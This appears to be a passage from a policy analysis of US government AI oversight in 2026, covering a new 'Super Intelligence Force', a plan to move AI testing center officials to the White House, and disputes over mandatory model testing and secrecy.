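Five days after the accord, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), says the group will coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers and infrastructure providers, but does not mention testing models.

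Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry. As intelligence director, he oversees the agencies that hold most of the classified information about threats. He has called SI a "national security issue" and opposes a pause in its development.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the appointments of Clayton and Michael favor secrecy and make consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities. Ferguson is also in the group, and his commission enforces consumer-protection law, which weakens this argument a little.

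On 12 October The Information, citing a White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. The White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions.

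In late November, however, NIST published its draft on measuring uplift under the center's name. This is consistent with the October report, which concerned only three people. White House officials can direct senior staff while the center's budget, agreements with developers and publications remain at NIST. The request for informal reporting to the White House, which the Associated Press described on 8 November, fits this arrangement. Neither account establishes that the three officials had changed offices.

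The Associated Press also wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That is not literally true, because the center and two security agencies had published their practices for control incidents three weeks earlier. The claim is more accurate for reports on how safely particular models perform, which Congress had asked about in August.

Supporters of closer White House involvement argue that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also help prevent another case like the one in June, when officials acted against Fable 5 although the center's researchers, by Anthropic's account, thought well of its safeguards. A center that reported to the White House could have given that opinion before the officials acted. But if the same officials had supervised both the test and the decision, outsiders would have had more reason to wonder whether the result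 had been adjusted to justify the decision.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some officials think the new cyber process, a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, repeats the center's work. The disagreement is mostly factual, and cleared staff could settle much of it by running both sets of tests on the same models. If the classified benchmark found dangerous abilities that the center had missed, it would be worth having.

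The government could also check whether developers would share less with an intelligence agency by comparing how early the NSA and the center receive each model, and whether each receives a version with reduced safeguards. An inspector general could compare the scientists' drafts with the final reports to find out whether White House officials change the center's findings.

The dispute over mandatory testing is only partly about facts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency runs it. Gottheimer thinks the government must examine powerful models before release. Suppose both accepted that, out of every 50 models, a 60-day review would stop one dangerous model and delay 49 harmless ones. They could still disagree about whether the review was worthwhile, because they might weigh a prevented attack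 against two months without useful products differently.

Toh's complaint about secrecy is mainly about values. He thinks officials should explain decisions of such public importance, even technically sound ones. An administration that regards model safety as a matter of national security can accept keeping its reasons secret. The center's duty to promote American AI also raises a question of values, because better tests cannot determine how much commercial advantage the country should give up for a more independent evaluator.
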